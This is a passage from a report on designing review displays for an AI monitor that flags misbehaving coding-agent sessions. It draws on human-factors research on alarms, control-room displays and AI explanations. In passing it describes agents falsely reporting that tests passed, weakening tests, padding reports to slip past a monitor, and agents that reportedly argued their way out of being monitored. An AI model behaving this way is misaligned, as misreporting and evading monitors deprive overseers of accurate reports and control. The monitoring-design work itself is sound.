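This result doesn't mean that a company should accept more misses to avoid false alarms. People with the miss-prone aid caught about 95% of the failures it missed, because the gauge was in front of them and they knew they had to watch it. A reviewer who sees only alerts has nothing comparable to watch. The experiment also had only eight people per group. The aid with false alarms went off on 72 of 80 trials, whereas the company's monitor flags 2.4% of sessions, so some of the harm may have come from constant interruption.

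### Why there is no general cut-off

Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon proposed in 2007 that an aid less than about 70% accurate is likely to make people do worse than they would without it. They scored 35 comparisons from 16 studies by whether the aid had significantly helped, significantly harmed or made no significant difference. A line fitted to those scores crossed from harm to help at 70% accuracy, with a 95% interval of 63% to 77%.

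Rein, Masalonis and colleagues repeated the analysis for the United States Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management* (2012), and the rule looked much less certain. They used the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance, and dropped studies without a proper comparison with unaided people. Across 34 comparisons from 12 studies, the line crossed at 65%, with an interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of the studies had found any harm. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the joystick-and-gauge experiment. Without those two, there would have been no crossing point to estimate.

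Whether a tool meets an accuracy cut-off also depends on how many uneventful cases one counts. Rein and colleagues tested whether a tool that warns air traffic controllers of future conflicts between aircraft was accurate enough. It passed when they counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly left unflagged, but failed when they counted none of those pairs. The problem is extreme in the company's stream, where even a monitor that never flagged anything would easily pass a 70% accuracy test.

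Rein and colleagues found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and how much it helped, although precision would be a more natural basis for a cut-off. In one of their studies, a visual search aid improved performance considerably even though only 23% of its alerts were correct. According to Zirk and colleagues, people in that study could check a location by holding the mouse over it for a second. Alerts that are usually false do little harm if each takes a second to check, but a lot more if each takes ten minutes. The company should therefore work out its own break-even precision from the time it takes to read a session and the harm done by missing a bad one.

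### Experiments with graded alarms

In 1988, Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz proposed alarms that show several levels of likelihood. Their participants did a tracking task while monitoring four numbers, with an aid that used colours or synthetic speech to show how likely it was that the numbers contained a signal. The aid had an advantage over a simple alarm, but only when the workload was high, and only four people took part.

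*Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) describes a larger test, in which 60 people ran a simulated chemical plant. They had to calculate and order missing chemicals, and also handle quality control. For quality control, an alarm system judged a new container every eight seconds and the participant decided whether to repair it. Participants gained points for correct orders and lost points for wrong repair decisions.

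Half of the participants had a simple system with green and red lights. The other half had a system with the same first threshold and a second, higher one. The second system gave 68 alerts. Sixteen were red, with the message that the molecular weight was too high, and 52 were amber, with the message that it was possibly too high. Fourteen of the red alerts were correct, but the amber ones were much less reliable. Some participants in each half could also click to check a container before deciding.

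When people had no option to check, those with the simple system repaired about two thirds of the containers it flagged. Those with alert levels repaired 99% of the containers with a red alert and 31% of those with an amber one, and made fewer wrong decisions overall. They still ignored some alerts, but mainly the amber ones, which were more often false.

When people could check alerts, the levels no longer improved their repair decisions. People with the simple system checked 92% of alerts. People with levels checked 92% of amber alerts but only 37% of red ones. For the other red alerts, they made the repair without checking. Both groups made equally few mistakes, but people with levels completed more orders in the other task, probably because they spent less time on checks.

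This second condition is closer to a reviewer's work, and it suggests that levels mainly save time when people can investigate. But checking an alert in the experiment took one click and showed a picture that settled the matter, whereas a transcript takes much longer to read and may leave the reviewer unsure. Acting on a red alert without checking was reasonable in the experiment, where 88% of red alerts were correct. If the company's reviewers did the same with their high alerts, of which 63% are correct, they would block about 13 good sessions without reading them.

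Colcombe, however, found in four experiments with a cockpit display of air traffic that people did worse on their other tasks when a lower threshold produced more false alarms, and that showing levels of likelihood did not offset this. Wiczorek and Manzey question how far a similar study by Wickens and Colcombe applies, because its levels showed the distance between aircraft, which is closer to urgency than to likelihood.

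Zirk and colleagues compared levels with the simpler option of raising the threshold. They gave 60 students the same kind of plant simulation, with no way to check the containers, and used four alarm systems that were equally good at separating faulty containers from sound ones:

| System | Precision of its alerts |
|---|---|
| One level, low threshold | 43% |
| Two levels | 88% and 29% |
| Three levels | 88%, 50% and 18% |
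| One level, higher threshold | 69% |

Compared with the first system, only the three levels and the higher single threshold made people better at telling faulty containers from sound ones. People also missed the fewest faulty containers with the higher single threshold, even though that system itself missed the most. Its alarms were reliable enough that people seem to have acted on more of the correct ones.

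The company could raise its threshold in the same way, by dropping the low level. The monitor would then miss 20 bad sessions instead of 5. Suppose reviewers don't read the flagged sessions and block a share of them equal to the alert's precision. They would stop 60% of the 30 bad sessions flagged at the high level, or 18, compared with 8 under the original single level. If they read every alert and recognised every bad session, they would stop 30 with the high threshold and 45 with the low one. A higher threshold is therefore better for a company whose reviewers can't investigate alerts, but not for one that gives them time to read.

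### Analysts and confident alerts

AI tools now help security analysts decide which alerts in their queues to take seriously. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) studied this work in a simulated security operations centre. Participants assessed a sequence of alerts, some harmless, some malicious, and some borderline or misleading. An AI tool recommended a priority and a severity for each, and conveyed its confidence through wording and visual emphasis rather than probabilities.

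Some participants gradually accepted more of the tool's recommendations, and accepted them faster. Others saw a misleading recommendation early on and kept checking and overriding the tool even after it had improved. Participants accepted firmly worded recommendations more readily than hedged ones, and sometimes gave the tone as a reason. When most recommendations sounded confident, participants moved more quickly towards accepting them automatically. This shift seemed slower when the recommendations varied more in how confident they sounded.

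These observations are plausible, but they are weak evidence. Malamas and Koutras do not report the number of participants, effect sizes or any statistical tests. Not all participants were security analysts. They also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same system behaviour, so it is unclear how only some participants could have met early errors.

Still, the company has good reason to avoid firm wording. "The agent falsified its test results" would be wrong for 20 of the 50 high alerts and 179 of the 194 low ones. "Possible false report of test results" is true of both levels, and reviewers can learn how the levels differ from an added count, such as "30 of last month's 50 high alerts were correct."

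### Colours, queues and buttons

A colour, like a single score, can mix up severity and likelihood. Bliss and colleagues used green, yellow and red for urgency, and Wiczorek and Manzey used amber and red for likelihood. Neither experiment tested whether people confuse the two meanings, so the advice to keep them apart is a design rule rather than an experimental finding. One way to follow it is to use colour for severity and a count for likelihood. Wiczorek and Manzey also repeated each colour in words, which helps people who have trouble telling red from green.

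Green for "no alert" suggests that the session is fine. In the plant simulation, the green light came with a message that the molecular weight was OK. The company's monitor has not established that any session is fine, and 5 of the 9,756 sessions with a green light would be bad. Green is even more misleading if it also appears when the monitor has not run. A neutral colour with the words "no alert" is more accurate, but this too is a design rule, as none of these experiments compared green with anything else.

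Putting the highest scores first helps a reviewer who can't read everything, as the difference between 9 and 30 bad sessions showed. But something is always at the top of the queue, however unlikely it is to be bad. If bad sessions became ten times rarer, at 5 in 10,000, the high level would contain about 3 correct alerts and 20 false ones. Its precision would fall from 60% to 13%, while the top of the queue would look much the same. The experiments described here didn't test how reviewers respond to this, but a recent count beside the queue would at least let them notice the change.

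Sorting scores into alert levels is a form of rounding, and it can mislead just as rounding a small risk to 0% does. A session that scores 0.899 gets a low alert and one that scores 0.901 gets a high alert, although their scores are nearly the same. The precisions of 8% for low alerts and 60% for high alerts are averages over each level, and the precision near the boundary is probably somewhere in between. Showing reviewers that an alert is close to the boundary might help, but a company would have to test whether they use that information.

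There is experimental evidence on the effect of defaults, though from a very different decision. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors, and 42% agreed when the default was not to donate, compared with 82% when the default was to donate. A reviewer who has read a transcript may be harder to influence, but one working quickly through 244 alerts may not be. Preselecting "dismiss" favours missing the 45 bad sessions, and preselecting "block" favours blocking the 199 good ones. Leaving both buttons unselected is the cautious choice, but for alert review this is again a design rule rather than an experimental finding.

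### A percentage that people misread

Turnitin sells software that many universities use to check student work for copied text. In April 2023 it added an indicator that showed the percentage of each essay it classified as AI-written. To calculate this, the software divided the essay into overlapping passages and scored each sentence for whether AI had written it.

A score of "40% AI" means that the detector attributed 40% of the text to AI, but it is easily misread as a 40% chance that the student cheated. The percentage doesn't show how reliable the result is. It would be the same whether the detector's confidence about that part of the text was close to certainty or barely over the threshold, and even "100%" can be a false alarm. Whether using AI was cheating depends on the rules of the course, which the detector doesn't take into account.

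Turnitin said that its detector wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human-written documents, counting a document as flagged only if the detector judged more than 20% of its text to be AI-written. Vanderbilt University, which switched the indicator off in August 2023, pointed out that students had submitted 75,000 papers through Turnitin in 2022, so a false alarm rate of 1% could have meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers. Teachers deciding how far to trust a flag need to know the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged papers that AI wrote. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all papers that AI wrote. If AI wrote 2% of the 75,000 papers and the detector caught 85% of those, it would correctly flag 1,275 papers and, at a 1% false alarm rate, wrongly flag 735, giving a precision of 63%.

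Soon after launching its AI detector, Turnitin reported that false positives were more common when the detector attributed less than 20% of the text to AI, and put an asterisk next to those scores as a warning. From July 2024, new reports showed only an asterisk for scores from 1% to 19%, without a number or any highlighted text. They still showed scores of 0% and scores of 20% or more.

Turnitin removed the low scores, which it had reason to consider unreliable. This created a sharp boundary, where an essay with 19% gets an asterisk and one with 20% gets a number, although the two differ by a sentence or so. Some teachers may think the asterisk means the software found nothing, and others may think it found something that isn't shown. Learning which reading is more common would take an experiment with teachers, because Turnitin's error rates don't measure it.

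The change also left the meaning of the remaining percentages as easy to mistake as before. A clearer report would name the quantity and keep it apart from the chance of an error:

> The detector attributed 40% of this essay's text to AI. This is not the probability that the student used AI. In our test, the detector gave a score this high to 8 of 1,000 essays that students had written without AI.

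The figure of 8 in 1,000 is invented, and it is only a false alarm rate. To report precision as well, the university would need to know how many of its flagged essays AI had really written, which it can rarely find out.

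## Showing when a monitor was not working or not applicable

In the examples so far, the monitor processed every session in full, and a session without an alert had scored below the threshold. In a real system, an alert can also be missing because the monitor never ran, received only part of the transcript, or raised an alert that got lost. If the screen shows the same blank field or green tick in all these cases, the reviewer can't tell them apart. A validity status separates them by showing whether the monitor ran, whether its data was complete and current, and whether anyone has tested it on that kind of case.

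### Five states behind a blank field

| State | Example | Chance that the session is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and not flagged | The monitor read the whole transcript and gave it 0.31 | 1 in 1,950 |
| Not checked | The monitor timed out | 1 in 200 |
| Checked on partial or old data | The monitor read only the first half | About 1 in 360 |
| Checked, but never tested on this kind of case | The monitor's test had only Python projects, and this one is in Java | Unknown |
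| Flagged but not delivered | The score was 0.83, but the message to the reviewer failed | About 1 in 5 |

These figures use the company's base rate of 0.5% and its monitor's usual error rates. The third also assumes that bad behaviour is equally likely to fall in either half of a session, so a monitor that reads only half catches 45% of bad sessions instead of 90%. A session that is still running belongs in the same row. If the monitor read the transcript at 10:00 and the agent kept working until 10:40, the result covers only the work done before 10:00.

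For the Java project, the chance would be 1 in 1,950 if the monitor worked as well as usual and about 1 in 200 if it caught nothing. The company doesn't know where in that range the true chance falls, and Java projects may also have a different base rate.

An undelivered alert is the worst state for a single session. A session with an undelivered alert is more than 300 times as likely to be bad as one the monitor checked and passed, yet the two look identical to the reviewer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports OpenAI's October 2026 disclosure that a monitor had kept recording findings while no one received an alert.

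### What a gap in coverage costs

Suppose the monitor is running but reads only 8,000 of the month's 10,000 sessions, and bad sessions are equally common among the rest.

| | Read | Not read | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Bad sessions | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Bad sessions with an alert | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Bad sessions without an alert | 4 | 10 | 14 |

The monitor's error rates have not changed, but 14 bad sessions now lack an alert instead of 5, and the monitor never read 10 of them. The company now catches 72% of its bad sessions, but its documentation still lists a detection rate of 90%.

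Reviewers are unlikely to notice the skipped sessions, because the alerts they see still have a precision of 18%. An attentive manager might notice that there were about 195 alerts that month instead of 244. But if the monitor had skipped only 5% of sessions, the count would have fallen by about 12, which is less than the 16 or so that a monthly count of this size varies by chance.

Once the company knows about the gap, fixing it takes little reviewer time. Reading the 2,000 sessions by hand, at 10 minutes each, would take 333 hours and find 10 bad ones. Running the monitor on them would produce about 49 alerts, 9 of them correct, which reviewers could read in about 8 hours. A "Not checked" label should therefore usually trigger another run of the monitor, and a person should see that label only if the second run fails too.

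The example assumes that the monitor skips sessions at random, which is optimistic. Monitors may well time out on the longest sessions, where an agent has had the most opportunity to do something wrong. If the 2,000 unread sessions contained 30 of the 50 bad ones, the monitor would catch 18 of the other 20, and 32 bad sessions would have no alert.

### The valve light at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should when pressure rose, but failed to close when the pressure fell. This left an opening in the reactor's cooling system. The plant had installed an indicator light for the valve in the control room because the valve had stuck open a year earlier. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the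 valve, not whether the valve had closed. The Commission concluded that this contributed to the confusion during the accident.

The light was one of several causes, and the President's Commission found that the operators' training was also deficient. The operators had trouble with other indicators too. Seconds into the accident, an operator noted that the emergency feedwater pumps were running but did not notice two lights showing that a valve on each feedwater line was closed. The closed valves kept water from reaching the steam generators.

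Monitoring displays can easily repeat both mistakes. "Monitoring: on" describes a setting, or at best a running process, like the pumps. "Alert sent" describes a command, like the valve light. Messages such as "The monitor read all of this session at 14:05" and "A reviewer opened this alert at 14:12" give the company the information it wants.

### What carries over from control rooms

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has detailed criteria for judging control-room displays. The current version of NRC's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines*, known as NUREG-0700, dates from 2020 and has a section on what operators should see when instruments or displays degrade. The criteria are not binding requirements, and a design that departs from one may still be acceptable. Several have a counterpart for AI monitors:

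| Rule in NUREG-0700 | Counterpart for a monitor | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark data as valid, invalid or unvalidated | Mark a result as complete, failed or outside the tested range | Yes, with different words |
| Make a failure visibly change the display | Replace the result with "not checked" | Yes |
| Show that the display is live, for example with the date and time | Show the time of the latest result | Yes, but a clock is not enough |
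| Separate directly sensed data from derived data | Separate the log, the monitor's score and the agent's own report | Yes |
| Check whether a reading is within its possible range | Check whether the score is between 0 and 1 | Catches only crude faults |
| Compare redundant instruments | Run a second monitor | Partly |
| Compare a reading with related physical quantities | Compare the agent's claims with its log | For some behaviours |

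On a control panel, "valid" means that a reading has passed its checks. Many reviewers would take the same word next to a monitor's "no alert" to mean that the session is fine, so the words need to change. The instruction "Read the whole transcript" is harder to misunderstand.

NRC also advises against using an "off" condition to attract attention to a message. A blank field for "not checked" goes against this advice because reviewers would have to notice that something is missing. Another rule gives each colour a single meaning, so green can't be used for both "checked and not flagged" and "monitor running".

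A single summary light can also hide which part failed. NRC recommends that test equipment that combines several checks in one "test passed" light also identify which signal failed. A single indicator of a monitor's health should likewise expand to show whether the problem is in collecting transcripts, running the monitor or delivering alerts.

The guidelines also warn that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. An AI monitor with a fallback can do this. Suppose the company's main monitor is overloaded and 2,000 sessions go to a smaller one that detects only 60% of bad sessions. Coverage is still 100%, but the number of bad sessions without an alert rises from 5 to 8. The display should therefore name the monitor that read each session.

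There is little direct evidence on how much these rules help. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025), which sets out the research behind that section of NUREG-0700, notes that few studies examine how degraded displays and instruments affect human performance. The rules also draw on earlier standards and experience from operating plants, so they are a reasonable starting point for a monitoring display, but the company would still have to test its own display.

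### Why an unfamiliar case gives no fault signal

Many faults in conventional instruments can be detected. A failed meter may point off its scale, and a range check can keep its reading out of an average. Some failed sensors give plausible readings, so plants compare redundant instruments. NRC also describes checks based on physics. For example, a plant can calculate the expected coolant flow from reactor power and the rise in coolant temperature, then compare it with the measured flow.

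A learned monitor still returns a score between 0 and 1 when given an unfamiliar case. In Kezendirane's test, the Gemini monitor missed every report padded with extra orders. It hadn't crashed or timed out, and all of its results would have passed a range check.

Adding a second monitor helps less than adding a second pressure sensor would, because similar models can make the same mistakes, as Yorke's eight configurations did. Disagreement between two monitors is a useful warning, but agreement is weak evidence that a case is familiar to either.

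Some agent behaviours allow a similar check, even though no physical law links a monitor's score to what the agent did. If an agent reports that all tests pass, software can search the log for a test run. This would catch the false report in the first example of a bad session, whatever the monitor's score, but it wouldn't catch an agent that weakened the tests before running them.

### Counts, timestamps and version records

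Software can determine most of the other states exactly. To find unread sessions, the company compares the number of finished sessions with the number that have a result. The count of finished sessions has to come from the system that runs the agents, because a monitor that never received a session has no record of it. Comparing the number of tokens the monitor read with the length of the transcript shows which sessions it read only in part.

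Comparing counts also reveals undelivered alerts. If 244 sessions scored above the threshold and only 200 alerts appeared in the review queue, 44 alerts are missing, and about 8 of those sessions are probably bad. The company should also count how many alerts reviewers have opened, because an alert can reach a queue that nobody is watching.

The clock that NRC gives as an example of a sign of life shows only that the screen is refreshing, and it would keep ticking even if the last result had arrived three hours ago. The time of the latest result is a better sign that the monitor is working, and it is also much better than the time of the latest alert. At 10,000 sessions a month, about 14 results arrive every hour, so three hours without one almost certainly means a fault, at least during working hours. Alerts arrive about once every three hours, so if they come at random, there is a 36% chance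 of seeing none in any three-hour period, even when everything works.

Delays should trigger a separate alarm. NRC cites guidance that plants should detect and signal when a communication system misses its time limit. The company could similarly alert reviewers to any session that has no monitor result within, say, 30 minutes of ending.

A version record shows whether the monitor in use is the one the company tested. It should include the model, the prompt, the threshold and the date of the test. Rewording the prompt alone changed the Llama monitor's error rates in Kezendirane's test. Software can compare the current settings with those in the record and mark results as "not tested in this configuration" if the settings differ. The record should also include the agent's version, but the company has to decide which changes to the agent are large enough to require a new test. If every small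 update triggers the warning, it will soon appear on every session.

### Known test cases

Comparing counts may miss a fault that affects both counts. A more direct check is to send a known bad session through the whole path at regular intervals and confirm that an alert reaches the review queue. The test session should enter where real sessions do. If it enters after the step that collects transcripts, that step could fail without anyone noticing.

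The planted session should be so blatant that the monitor always flags it. Otherwise, a missing alert could mean either that the path is broken or that the monitor missed the session. Because the session is so easy to catch, a successful test shows only that the path works, and the company can't use it to estimate the detection rate. Planted sessions can also test reviewers, but they need to be more realistic for that.

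One test case is enough to reveal a path that has failed completely, but partial failures take longer to find. If the path loses 10% of alerts at random, there is still a 35% chance that ten test cases in a row will all arrive. The company needs 29 arrivals in a row to say with 95% confidence that the path is losing less than 10%. At one test case an hour, that takes a little over a day.

The company must also keep these cases out of its statistics. If hourly tests were counted, they would add 720 correct alerts to the month's 45 and raise the monitor's apparent precision from 18% to 79%.

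### Detecting unfamiliar sessions

Simple rules can identify some sessions that the monitor's test didn't cover by comparing the programming language, transcript length and tools used with the record of the test. These rules are crude but can prevent large errors. For example, a length limit would have marked the very long prompts on which Kramár and colleagues' averaging probe failed.

Other differences are harder to write as rules, so developers also use statistical detectors. One kind uses a model to turn each session into a list of numbers, so that similar sessions get similar numbers. It then measures how far a new session is from the sessions used to test the monitor, and marks the new session as unfamiliar if the distance is above a threshold.

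The validity status is therefore also an estimate, with its own error rates. Suppose 500 of the company's 10,000 sessions involve a kind of task that was absent from the monitor's test. The company sets the detector's threshold so that 5% of familiar sessions are wrongly marked as unfamiliar, and the detector then catches 80% of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Unfamiliar sessions | Familiar sessions | Total |
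|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as unfamiliar | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Not marked | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

More than half of the marks are wrong, and 100 unfamiliar sessions still look like ordinary ones. If only 50 sessions were unfamiliar, 7% of the marks would be right. The base rate affects this detector the same way it affects the monitor.

The 80% in this example is invented, and a real company would find it hard to measure because the result would depend on which unfamiliar sessions it chose for the test. Recipes and poems are easy to tell from coding sessions, so a detector tested on them could score close to 100% and still miss a new kind of coding task. A better test is to leave out one kind of real session at a time, such as all database work, and see how often the detector marks it as unfamiliar.

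Unfamiliarity is also only a rough guide to whether the monitor is wrong. A monitor may handle a Java project well even if nobody has tested it on one. It is more dangerous when a transcript looks familiar but the monitor is wrong. Kezendirane's padded reports came from the same task and tools as the other reports, so a detector that measures overall similarity might well have treated them as familiar. The way of cheating was new, but it may take up only a few lines of a transcript.

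Marking a session as unfamiliar helps only if someone can act on it. Gaube and colleagues use the term "handover" for people taking over when an AI system has failed or reached the limit of its competence, and they point out that people need enough awareness of the situation to do this safely. Reading all 875 marked sessions would take the company's reviewers 146 hours. Testing the monitor on a sample of database sessions would probably be a better use of their time, because the result would apply to all future sessions of that kind.

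### Wording the status and deciding who sees it

For a session without an alert, the company's screen could show one of these lines in place of a blank field:

> No alert. Monitor 3.2 read the whole transcript at 14:05, after the session ended.

> Not checked. The monitor timed out twice. A third attempt starts at 15:00.

> Partly checked. The monitor read the first 32,000 of 210,000 tokens and raised no alert on that part.

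> No alert, but we have not tested this monitor on Java projects.

> Possibly unfamiliar. In September 2026, 400 of the 875 sessions with this note were of a kind we had not tested.

An undelivered alert doesn't need a separate line, because software that has a record of it can deliver it. If the reviewer should have seen it earlier, the alert can show both times: "Raised at 14:05, delivered at 17:20."

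Reviewers don't need all of this information. NRC recommends grading notices by how urgently someone has to act and sending them to whoever can act on them, such as operators or maintenance staff. A reviewer can decide what to do about one unread session but can't repair the system that skipped 2,000, so the engineers who run the monitor need to know about those immediately. Managers need the coverage figure next to any count of bad sessions. If the count falls from 45 to 36 in a month when the monitor read only 8,000 of 10,000 sessions, the drop could be due to the unread sessions rather than an improvement.

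A status line may also fail to change what people do, as the reliability indicator did in Okamura and Yamada's drone experiment. Where a missed session could do serious damage, the company can hold the agent's changes until the monitor has processed the whole session. This delays the work, and if the monitor were down for three hours, about 42 sessions would be waiting when it came back.

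## Explanations and evidence shown beside the signal

Even when a monitor has read the whole session, its alert may be wrong. A count such as "30 of last month's 50 high alerts were correct" shows a reviewer how often this happens but doesn't help them find the 20 false alerts. To do that, they need information about the session itself. A display can add the evidence, the monitor's written reasons, or interpretability output, which is information about how the monitor arrived at its score.

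| Addition | Example for a false test report | What the reviewer can check | What the reviewer must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The agent's claim that all tests pass, next to the commands it ran | Whether the claim matches the log | That the excerpt leaves out nothing important |
| Written reasons | "The agent never ran the tests" | Each factual statement, if it points to a place in the log | That these reasons actually produced the score |
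| Interpretability output | Highlighted words, a probe reading of 0.94, or an active internal feature with the label "deception" | Whether the highlighted words look relevant | That the highlight, reading or label means what it appears to mean |

### What a reviewer can check

Evidence is easy to show when an agent did something it shouldn't have, such as deleting a database. In the false test report, the problem is that the agent never ran the tests, and no single line of the log shows that. If the display quotes only the claim that all tests pass, honest and false reports look the same. It could instead show a search result, such as "412 commands, none of which runs a test". But if the agent ran its tests through a script with an unusual name, the search would miss them, so the reviewer also needs a link to the full log.

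A monitor's written reasons can be false. Kezendirane's small Llama monitor flagged the right reports but described removals that had never happened. Reasons can also be true but have little to do with the score. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how coherent and understandable it seems to people, from its faithfulness, or how well it matches the model's actual decision process. A reader can judge only plausibility. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time on average.

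Reviewers usually need an explanation to be true more than they need it to be faithful to the monitor's actual reasons for raising the alert. If the agent claimed to have run a test and the log shows no test run, the alert is correct regardless of why the monitor raised it. Faithfulness matters more to the engineers, who want to know where the monitor will fail next.

Highlighted words are harder to interpret. One way to produce them is to delete each word in turn, rerun the monitor, and highlight the words whose removal changes the score most. Sun points out that scores for individual words can't capture relations between words. Whether a test report is false depends on such a relation, between a claim in one place and the commands somewhere else.

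### Agreement with wrong answers

An explanation that simply makes people agree with an AI system will look helpful whenever the system is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, for example, but the experiment included only cases where the advice was correct. An experiment has to include wrong advice to test whether explanations help people distinguish it from correct advice.

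*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared explanations with a display of the AI system's confidence alone, in three tasks with 1,626 participants. In one task, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. They got 82% right unaided, and the AI system got 84% right. With the system's recommendation and confidence, people got 89% right. When the display also highlighted the words that had most influenced the recommendation, they got 88% right. Highlights that one of the researchers had chosen by hand did no better.

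These averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and on logic questions from a law school admission test, explaining the recommendation made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. If a review opened with praise but ended in disappointment, a reader who saw the praise highlighted could easily stop there. On book reviews, however, the highlights improved accuracy on the system's mistakes by about 5 points. Bansal and colleagues suggest that those mistakes were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on the system less. This was possible because they were shown the right answer after every review, which people reviewing alerts rarely are.

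Longer explanations can also make people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them spot mistakes. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, people's estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal confidence. The researchers then compared long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, with versions of about nine words, enough for the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". People had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the AUROC was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest versions.

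Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment separate from the one on displayed probabilities. In it, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI system's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was about the same, at 48.8%, after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

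The closest evidence to alert review comes from *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), which collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was being deceptive. In one condition, people saw up to three candidate answers from a language model, each with a short rationale. The candidates appeared in random order without the model's confidence, to avoid steering people towards the model's top answer. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% compared with 62.5% without help. But accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on items the model got wrong by itself, and rose by 7.3 points on items it got right. People also recognised 81.2% of the unsafe agent plans, down from 89.7% without help.

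Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons between conditions don't establish what caused the differences. The rationales were also shown together with the candidate answers, so either could have caused them. The pattern should still concern anyone who runs a monitor whose alerts are mostly false. The AI systems in these experiments were usually right, while the company's alerts are wrong 82% of the time. If the same shifts applied to its 244 alerts, reviewers would correctly confirm alerts on about 3 more of the 45 bad sessions and wrongly confirm alerts on about 32 more of the 199 good ones.

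### Evidence without a verdict

One remedy is to show people what the AI system found and withhold its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind. People checked sentences written by the Gemini model for factual errors. An AI assistant helped them by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them, and giving a verdict and a confidence score. Separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of this output. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, and its verdicts were right on only 60.5% of them.

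People who saw only the search results and quotations got 79.3% right when the assistant's hidden verdict was correct, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When the verdict was wrong, they got 64.0% right, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict got about 86% right when the assistant was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. In this experiment, only the display with quotations and no verdict improved accuracy when the assistant was right without reducing it when the assistant was wrong.

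Software had confirmed that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results. A company can check in the same way that each passage a monitor quotes appears in the transcript. This removes invented evidence, but the monitor may still quote only passages that support one side.

In a later round, quotations no longer made a detectable difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence now reduced accuracy. By then the rater pool had more practice, and accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore need to change as they gain experience.

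Other work suggests that explanations compete with evidence for people's attention. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims, along with its certainty and two source documents they could click to open. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. A second group instead saw an explanation of why the system was uncertain, such as a conflict between the two documents. The researchers expected this explanation to reduce overreliance. The third group saw no real explanation. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

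| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 39 points |
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| None | 73% | 36% | 37 points |

All three groups distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones about equally well. The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict, how confident they were in their decision or how much they trusted the system. However, 55% to 57% of people who had an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those who had none. Reading less did no measurable harm in this experiment, but the explanations were consistent with the verdict, and the researchers had edited them for quality. A monitor's unedited explanations may be a worse substitute for reading the log.

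Evidence can persuade people who don't examine it properly. In one study that removed the names of sources, some participants treated the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. In the trivia tournaments that Gor and colleagues studied, teams answered first and then saw suggestions from two AI teammates. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But people also trusted explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI teammate was right.

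### Heatmaps from biased models

A heatmap colours the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output, much as highlighting marks influential words in a text. In principle, it could expose a model that relies on the wrong part of an image. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions came from deliberately biased models, such as one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps, and the heatmaps from the biased models highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

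| AI predictions | Accuracy without heatmap | Accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

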